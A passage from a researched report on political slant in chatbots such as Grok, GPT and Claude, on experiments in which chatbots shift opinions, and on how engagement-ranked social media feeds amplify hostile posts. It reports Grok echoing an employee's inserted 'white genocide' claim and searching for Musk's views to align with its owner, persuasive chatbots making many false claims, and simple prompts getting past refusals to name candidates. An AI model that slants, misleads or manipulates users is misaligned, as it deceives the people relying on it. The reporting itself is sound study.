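It isn't always clear who steered a model. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI for changing the prompt without approval. In May, according to The Decoder, a staff member acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated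 the idea in public until xAI disabled the change. If xAI's account is right, individuals deliberately steered Grok in both cases, not the company. But xAI would still be responsible for the controls that let one employee change what millions of people read.

Prompt changes can also be temporary. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* notes that later adjustments brought Grok closer to neutral again.

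Grok is also good evidence that a company doesn't choose all of its model's politics. Musk complained publicly that Grok was too "woke", yet some of its answers moved left while xAI was pushing it right. Users in Free Systems also rated Grok furthest left. Grok's training probably gave it leanings that its owner disliked and that a few lines of instructions did not fully override.

### When Grok looked up Musk's opinions

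In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this on the first try. When he asked Grok for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and replied "Palestine".

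Willison found no instruction to follow Musk's views in Grok's system prompt, which Grok repeated freely. The prompt did tell Grok to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that Grok had learned that Musk owned xAI and, because the prompt identified xAI as its builder, treated Musk's opinion as relevant when someone asked for its own. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok compared the arguments on both sides at length and didn't search for Musk's views.

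xAI later gave much the same explanation. According to the company, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but looked for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to "align itself with the company". This is xAI's account of its own product, but the missing instruction and the effect of the wording both support it. If it is correct, nobody had to order Grok to copy its owner's views. Musk's public profile and a question addressed to "you" were enough.

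xAI responded with another instruction, telling Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI considered the habit of looking up Musk's views wrong for a truth-seeking AI. Willison (2025) quoted a further instruction to trust its "own knowledge and values", and avoid searching, when users asked about its preferences. This stops the search, but a model's own values also come from training that the company designed. Grok could still imitate Musk without looking him up, and users would have no search record to notice.

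### Which candidates do Grok and GPT recommend?

Grok's politics looked different again before the 2026 American midterm elections. On 21 October, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races. Convovo told the models to give one name and not to hedge. Each model could search the web and answered three times per race. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) calculated the results from Convovo's public data. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4 percent of the time (1,082 of 1,111) and Grok chose the Republican 91.7 percent of the time (952 of 1,038).

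Those percentages leave out 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok. The test also used the developer interface, while the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test therefore didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to using the numbers to measure everyday advice. But Parikh said that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced largely similar recommendations. Many businesses also build products on the developer interface.

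A forced choice exaggerates a leaning, because a model with a slight preference can pick the same party every time. But that doesn't easily explain why the two models went in opposite directions. Developers of large models use much the same public web, so pre-training documents alone are unlikely to explain nearly unanimous support for different parties. Some later choice by the companies probably matters, whether in post-training, search or hidden instructions.

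Convovo's follow-up test suggests search as a possible cause. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because the test made both changes at once, either could have caused the refusals. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Those tokens might contain political guidance or just instructions for using tools.

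The result doesn't show that Grok favours Republicans in every setting. Vetto, a company that tests AI models, ran simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a user tested the model's neutrality. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34 percent for GPT-5.5. Vetto tested an older version of Grok on a different task and used other AI models as judges. A chatbot could pass such a test by staying out of an argument and still favour one party when a user insists that it give a name.

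### Anthropic's published traits

Anthropic also steers its chatbot's politics on purpose, but towards a different goal. When it introduced its even-handedness test in 2025, it published some of the character traits it trains Claude to have. One is to answer political questions in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. Another is to be as reticent about its opinions on subjects like abortion and gun control as most professionals are with the public. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid writing propaganda or rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

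Anthropic trains these traits into Claude during post-training by rewarding answers that are closer to the written descriptions, so they affect its behaviour even in products that don't use Anthropic's system prompt. They are therefore harder to remove than one of xAI's instructions. They are also harder for outsiders to test, since nobody else can train the same Claude without them.

Publishing the traits at least lets people compare the goal with the results. Claude scores well on Anthropic's own test, but in the Washington Post's test it often gave only left-leaning arguments. A reader who saw only those arguments could well guess that Claude was liberal. Since Anthropic explicitly trains Claude not to give that impression, the remaining lean is probably unintended. There is no good evidence that the company publishes one goal and pursues another. In his accusation, Vance doesn't distinguish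 between failing to remove a slant and choosing to build one in.

### China's rules for generative AI

The Chinese government states its political demands openly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity. The measures also prohibit discrimination and require respect for intellectual property. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

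A technical document from February 2024 shows how companies can carry this out. Developers must sample each source of training data before using it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful, as the Chinese rules define those terms. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it should refuse.

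A company can't satisfy these requirements by refusing everything political, because the document also calls for a second set of questions that the chatbot should normally answer. Some of these are about China's political system and history, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of the set. Developers therefore need a model that gives officially acceptable answers on those subjects. They can work towards this by removing documents from the training data, choosing different examples for post-training or adding filters to the finished service. A tester who finds a pro-government answer can't tell which of these methods produced it, even though the government's intention is clear.

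The rules also don't make every Chinese model favour China on every subject. In Bladon and Bent's test, only Qwen clearly favoured China. Their stories avoided the topics that Chinese regulators care about most, and they tested downloadable models, which lack any filters a company adds to its own app. Someone running a Chinese model on a computer in Europe may therefore get a different answer from someone using the same company's chatbot in Beijing.

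## Do slanted chatbots change what people think?

Experiments show that chatbots can change their users' opinions, which makes the companies' influence over chatbots matter more. A political conversation of less than ten minutes with a chatbot typically shifts people's opinions by a few points on a 100-point scale, and part of the shift remains a month later. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. There is less evidence that chatbots shift opinions when they just answer with their ordinary slant, and the effects look smaller.

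### When researchers tell a chatbot to persuade

In December 2025, *Nature* published a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which voters talked to chatbots that argued for a particular candidate. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Gizmodo, and the team ran similar ones for the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

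A person can move several points on such a scale and still vote the same way. But roughly one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said their voting intention had changed. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded, or more willing to report the change the researchers seemed to want.

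*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, their agreement moved an average of 9.4 percentage points toward the model's position. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

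The table shows how much different changes to the chatbot added to its effect.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies each time (downloadable models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
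| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

Tailoring arguments to each person, the method many people fear, made the least difference to how persuasive the chatbots were. Telling the model to appeal to the user's moral values was less effective than just telling it to be persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with checkable claims. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models are "just good clear explainers".

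Many of those claims were wrong, however. A model with web search rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims accurate, and its ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, and that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

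The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply 25 facts about one policy runs out of accurate ones.

These methods don't require a large company's resources. Choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

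All this is good evidence of what a campaign or a government could do with a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to explain a tax proposal, because nobody has told that chatbot to change the user's mind.

### When nobody tells it to persuade

For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. They had 695 of them discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The models had instructions to discuss politics but not to persuade, yet all three favoured Biden in their replies, even to Trump supporters.

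Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after five exchanges with a chatbot. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Trump supporters raised it from 8.1 to 10.6, and people who had been exactly neutral raised it from 50 to 54.2. Biden supporters didn't change, partly because many had already given him all 100 points. The other 240 participants wrote down their thoughts about the candidates instead of talking to a chatbot. Chatbot users moved towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points more than this group, depending on the model.

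The study's best-known result, that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, makes the effect look larger than it was. The researchers counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden vote. The change of about 2 points in average support is a better measure.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the slant. The control group didn't talk to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of slanted answers from the effect of discussing policies with any well-informed partner. GPT-4 had the mildest slant of the three models but the largest effect. Among neutral participants, those who received more pro-Biden replies did move further, which suggests that slant mattered. But users help shape the replies they get. *What is the Causal Effect of a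 Conversation?* (2026) illustrates this with a therapist and an internet troll who are in the same experimental group but would probably have very different conversations. Traits that draw more pro-Biden replies from a chatbot might also make a person easier to move towards Biden.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while a neutral version had none. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could discuss the budget with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who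 talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

The three versions used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one emphasised the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and vulnerable residents. An ordinary chatbot can be slanted in the same way without saying anything false, though the planted bias was much stronger than ordinary slant. On the Political Compass, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the statements, the conservative one on 6 percent and the liberal one on none.

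The other task produced a more relevant result, partly by accident. Participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, including the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law that liberals tend to support. On the subjects that liberals favour, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. This could be the effect of GPT-3.5's ordinary slant, or perhaps many people like a wildlife law once they learn what it does.

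Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the positions of 43 models and ran an experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. This supports the idea that a model's leaning can influence users' views, though how far it applies to everyday chats depends on whether the model was explaining the issue or arguing about it.

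Together, these studies make it likely that ordinary slant shifts some people's opinions a little. But none isolates that effect, and the models they tested are old. Today's chatbots write better explanations, and some also present both sides more consistently.

### Does it help to notice the bias?

In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 54 percent of the people who talked to a biased chatbot correctly said afterwards that it was biased. The researchers had deliberately made the bias strong, so ordinary slant is probably easier to miss. Americans in the Polarization Research Lab's study did notice slant in ordinary answers, but they had been asked to look for it by comparing answers side by side.

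Noticing the bias didn't protect people either, as those who recognised it were swayed about as much as those who didn't. But the study was small, so it could have missed a modest protective effect. People also reported the bias only after the conversation. A chatbot that pushed harder might have been easier to recognise as biased and more persuasive, which would hide any protection from noticing the bias.

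Some people react against a chatbot they consider biased. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, some Trump supporters became more committed to Trump, and one complained about "the crap the AI spouted (though well spoken)". Others moved towards Biden after answers that seemed fair to them, so a mild slant may sometimes persuade opponents better than an obvious one.

Knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's slant at most weakly. Fisher and colleagues found that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on the subjects that conservatives favour, but most of their other comparisons showed no clear difference. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that familiarity with language models, following the news and interest in politics made no difference to the effect. These findings give little support for relying on AI education to protect voters from slant, though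 it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

### What people learn from chatbots

A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful, because people should sometimes change their minds when they learn something. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, and the changes were almost the same size in both groups. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government institute where much of the team works, adds that this held for all four issues tested and even when the chatbots were told to be more persuasive.

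This can be true despite the poor accuracy of Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive chatbots, because even those chatbots made more true claims than false ones, and people can learn true facts from a one-sided selection. Someone who hears five accurate arguments for a higher minimum wage and none against it will do better on a quiz about the minimum wage and may also move to the left. Knowledge tests therefore can't rule out an effect of slant.

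American results are similar. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, gave people ChatGPT, Google Search or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. A chatbot can also inform people without changing their opinions, at least if its designers aim for that. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested one built to give balanced information about parties. Users learned more about what the parties stood for, but their opinions of the parties didn't change.

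Persuasion by chatbots can sometimes be beneficial. Potter and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 significantly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted more than two months. The researchers designed the conversations to change people's minds, so the result belongs with the other evidence on deliberate persuasion. Depending on its instructions, a chatbot can use the same ability to correct a false belief or win votes for a candidate.

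Chatbots can also help where other information is scarce. School board candidates may get little press coverage, and few voters would watch an hour-long video of a campaign forum. Before a school board election in 2026, Rand uploaded such a video and asked an AI which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the choices.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

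Recent estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Center attributes the 8 percent figure to Pew Research Center and the 40 percent figure to a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The 8 percent figure is hard to check because the question-by-question results Pew published for the cited survey include nothing on elections.

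Question wording makes a big difference to estimates of how many people get news from chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 49 percent of adults said they used chatbots, and 13 percent said yes when asked if they ever got news from them. In an earlier survey, Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 25 percent said they got news this way often, sometimes or rarely. Chatbots are unlikely to have lost half their news audience while their overall use was growing. People who rarely get news from chatbots may answer "no" when "rarely" isn't an option.

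Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information also vary. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that in April 2026, about 56 percent of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which suggests that up to 44 percent did so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that in May, 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election.

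Many more people read AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60 percent of American adults read the AI summaries above search results. The persuasion experiments tested conversations, so their results may not apply to these short summaries.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 89.5 percent of user requests in political conversations are for finding information, writing or working with documents, so few of these conversations resemble a debate. A chatbot has little opportunity to change someone's vote while helping them with a letter to a government office.

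### From the laboratory to daily life

The experiments may overstate chatbots' influence on everyday users. The researchers paid people to discuss one political topic and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven, so the conversations interested them. Even so, the team doubts that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot when they could be doing something else. Outside the experiments, people also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns.

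The number of users also limits the effect. Suppose 15 percent of voters consult chatbots and each moves 2 points towards the same candidate, roughly as in Potter and colleagues' experiment. Average support across the electorate would then change by only 0.3 points, though that could still matter in a very close race.

On the other hand, one short conversation may understate the influence of a chatbot that someone uses for years, on hundreds of subjects, without expecting to be persuaded. The long-term influence depends largely on how the effects fade. If a chatbot shifts a user's views by 3 points every month and 40 percent of any shift survives each month, the total shift would level off at 5 points, because the fading would cancel out the gains. But if the part that survives the first month is permanent, the shifts would keep adding up. The experiments haven't followed people for long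 enough to tell which happens.

Real chatbots also adapt to their users, which most of these experiments didn't allow for. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions through their own accounts, with memory on and off. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. The results are preliminary and the effect of memory is tiny, but they suggest that a chatbot that remembers its user may reinforce existing views a little more than a fresh conversation in a laboratory would.

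A more informative experiment would randomly assign people chatbots with different slants for several months and track their opinions and votes. Researchers have changed people's social media feeds during real elections, but Potter and colleagues warn that a similar field experiment with chatbots would raise ethical problems because it could influence how people vote.

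## What harm do engagement-driven feeds do?

Researchers have tested feeds by changing what thousands of real users see for weeks at a time, which nobody has yet done with chatbots. The best-supported finding is that ranking by engagement shows people angrier and more hostile political posts than they would otherwise see, including many they say they don't want. Its effect on their politics is less clear. Switching X's feed algorithm on moved some users' political opinions to the right, but switching off the algorithms of X, Facebook and Instagram had almost no effect on users' political opinions.

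### How an insult outranks a popular post

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to this method in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. In spring 2023, Twitter published the weights it gave to different reactions. No major platform had done this before, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

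To score a post, the algorithm multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by that reaction's weight and adds the results. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after an early correction by Twitter's engineers: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback such as clicking "not interested", and −369 for reporting the post.

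Suppose Twitter is choosing which of two posts about the minimum wage to show a user. The first is a clear explanation by an economist, and the second calls everyone who wants a higher minimum wage an idiot. The weights in this table are real, but the probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
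| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 0.5% | 0.0050 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.0675 | 3% | 0.4050 |
| Total | | | 0.1275 | | 0.4200 |

The user is five times as likely to like the explanation, but the insult scores more than three times as high, so it appears first. Nearly all of the insult's points come from the 3 percent chance that the user will reply to it, even if only to object.

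The negative weights offer some protection. If the insult also had a 0.4 percent chance of drawing negative feedback, it would lose 0.296 points and fall just below the explanation. Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by flagging what they don't want. But the weight helps only if annoyed users click "not interested", and many people's first response to an insult is to argue.

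JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply predictions about one user and don't count reactions that a post has already received. People often misread them as exchange rates. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet on an early reading. In the corrected list, a reply has 13.5 times the weight of a retweet and 27 times the weight of a like, but one actual reply still doesn't cancel out 27 actual likes. Replies are also much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the ranking. In the example, the explanation gets only slightly more points from replies than from likes.

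X has since reduced the weight on replies. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 gave a reply about 5 points, a repost 1, a like 0.5 and copying a post's link about 20. With a reply at 5, the insult would still outscore the explanation, 0.165 to 0.085. The explanation would score higher only if the weight on replies fell below 1.8. X keeps adjusting the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows each code release, put a like at 0.708 in early December.

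Lowering the weight on replies can also favor tweets that link to unreliable sites. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, classified tweets about the 2024 American election by the reliability of the websites they linked to. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of engagement for those linking to unreliable sites and 46.4 percent for those linking to reliable ones. People tended to pass on dubious stories with one click. A formula that adds up all types of engagement lets enough likes and retweets make up for a lack of replies.

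Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation and tested other formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable sources relative to reliable ones, and sometimes increased it. They had more success with a threshold that holds a post back until the system predicts enough replies and quotes, which they treat as signs of thought. This seems a promising way to slow false stories, at least in a simulation. It would not stop the insult in the example, because the insult draws plenty of replies that involve little thought.

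Even with the weights, outsiders can't work out from the code what people will see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed and traced back through the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Researchers therefore have to compare real feeds to find out what ranking promotes.

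### What ranking promotes

A feed may be angry because the algorithm favours anger or because the user chose to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues designed a study to separate these two causes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* first appeared in 2023 and was published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its hostility to the other side and how it made them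 feel about each side.

The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. A dash means the question applied only to political tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
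| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 would mean that the algorithm's average political tweet was angrier than about 77 percent of the chronological ones. The other effects are much smaller. The last row matters most for judging harm, because people might simply enjoy angry politics. Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, though they slightly preferred its selection overall. The algorithm's tweets also made readers a little happier on average. There is therefore good evidence that feeds ignore what people want when showing political tweets, but little evidence that they do so with other tweets.

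Participants rated the tweets one by one in a survey, which is a more reflective way of reading than scrolling. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings for the tweets' content, so the participants' politics probably don't explain the pattern.

The team also built a third feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for would reduce one harm of engagement ranking while perhaps shutting out more opposing views. However, the third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. A real platform with more civil posts from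 the other side to choose from might do better.

Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes a 2026 PNAS study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. They then compared each person's values with the posts in the algorithmic "For You" feed and in the "Following" feed of accounts the person had chosen. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with.

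This agrees with Milli and colleagues' findings and suggests that the problem didn't end with Twitter's old formula. But a post that conflicts with someone's values may still be worth reading, and Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says feeds shouldn't "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". According to Stanford's summary, feeds also drift further from users' values as algorithms get better at reading behaviour, but a comparison of two feeds can't show that.

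Ranking can also favour one political side. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in both the chronological and algorithmic feeds of hundreds of American users in 2023. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both, but the algorithm narrowed the gap. It had a larger effect on the sources of posts, cutting the share from news outlets from 26.7 to 11.3 percent and raising the share from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 percent.

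Elon Musk owned the company by then, but that doesn't show he ordered the tilt, since the weights on reactions can tilt a feed without anyone intending it. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, also favoured right-wing content.

### Does the feed change people's views?

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for thousands of randomly chosen users for about three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, nor did their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other.

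In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook's algorithm was not in its normal state during the experiment. Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, and news from untrustworthy sources spread less while they were in force. The algorithmic feed therefore probably carried less of this news than usual, so comparing it with the chronological feed could have missed harm that the usual algorithm does. This is a serious objection to treating the result as a general verdict on Facebook. It is a weaker objection to the broader finding, because a later experiment on X, without Meta's emergency measures, also found that switching the algorithm off had no political effect.

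Gauthier and colleagues ran that experiment in summer 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one of them. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

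The 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed showed no significant change in their political attitudes when they switched to the chronological one. The results were different for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm were more likely than those who stayed to:

- consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2 versus 19.6 percent)
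- hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (40.9 versus 33.4 percent)
- give priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (a difference of 4.7 percentage points).

Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right, enough to take someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. Switching it on or off changed neither affective polarization nor which party people supported. The shift in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

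This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary feed algorithm can change political opinions. The effect is small, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, and their combined measure makes it unlikely that the result comes from chance findings on a few of many questions. Chance also doesn't easily explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people and an equally large shift in the other direction would probably have been visible.

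The two halves of the study, however, involved different kinds of people. Chronological users had changed X's default setting. They were slightly older, more often college graduates and more interested in hard news. The researchers adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. People who choose the chronological setting may care more about controlling what they see and react differently to what the algorithm adds.

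### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. Suppose someone switches from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one. It shows them posts by conservative activists they have never heard of, and they follow two of the activists. When they switch back, they still see those activists' posts, because the chronological feed shows everything from the accounts they follow. Someone who has used the algorithm for years followed most of these accounts long ago, so turning it off for seven weeks removes little of its influence.

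The data support several steps of this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the people who were switched had then gone back to a chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts would have taken up 9.0 percentage points more of it, an increase of 60 percent. But switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

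This could reconcile the results from X and Meta. Guess and colleagues removed an algorithm that people were already using, as did the half of the X experiment that also found no effect. Neither result shows what happened when those users first encountered the algorithm. Experiments in which people quit a platform also fit this explanation, because quitting removes the followed accounts along with the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, giving up social media appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

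Following new accounts probably explains only part of the lasting effect, since even among long-term users of the algorithmic feed, only about one in ten followed a conservative account by the researchers' measure. A simpler possibility is that opinions persist. Someone whom the feed persuaded two years ago that the Trump investigations were unfair has no particular reason to change their mind when the order of posts changes. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows that Facebook's algorithm ever shifted its users' views. To find out, researchers would need to switch it on for people who had never used it, and few such people remain.

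The result matters for regulation. Bekavac and Mayer note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. People may value this choice for its own sake, but if the influence of ranking lasts after they switch it off, the option will protect new users better than existing ones.

### Moving only the hostile posts

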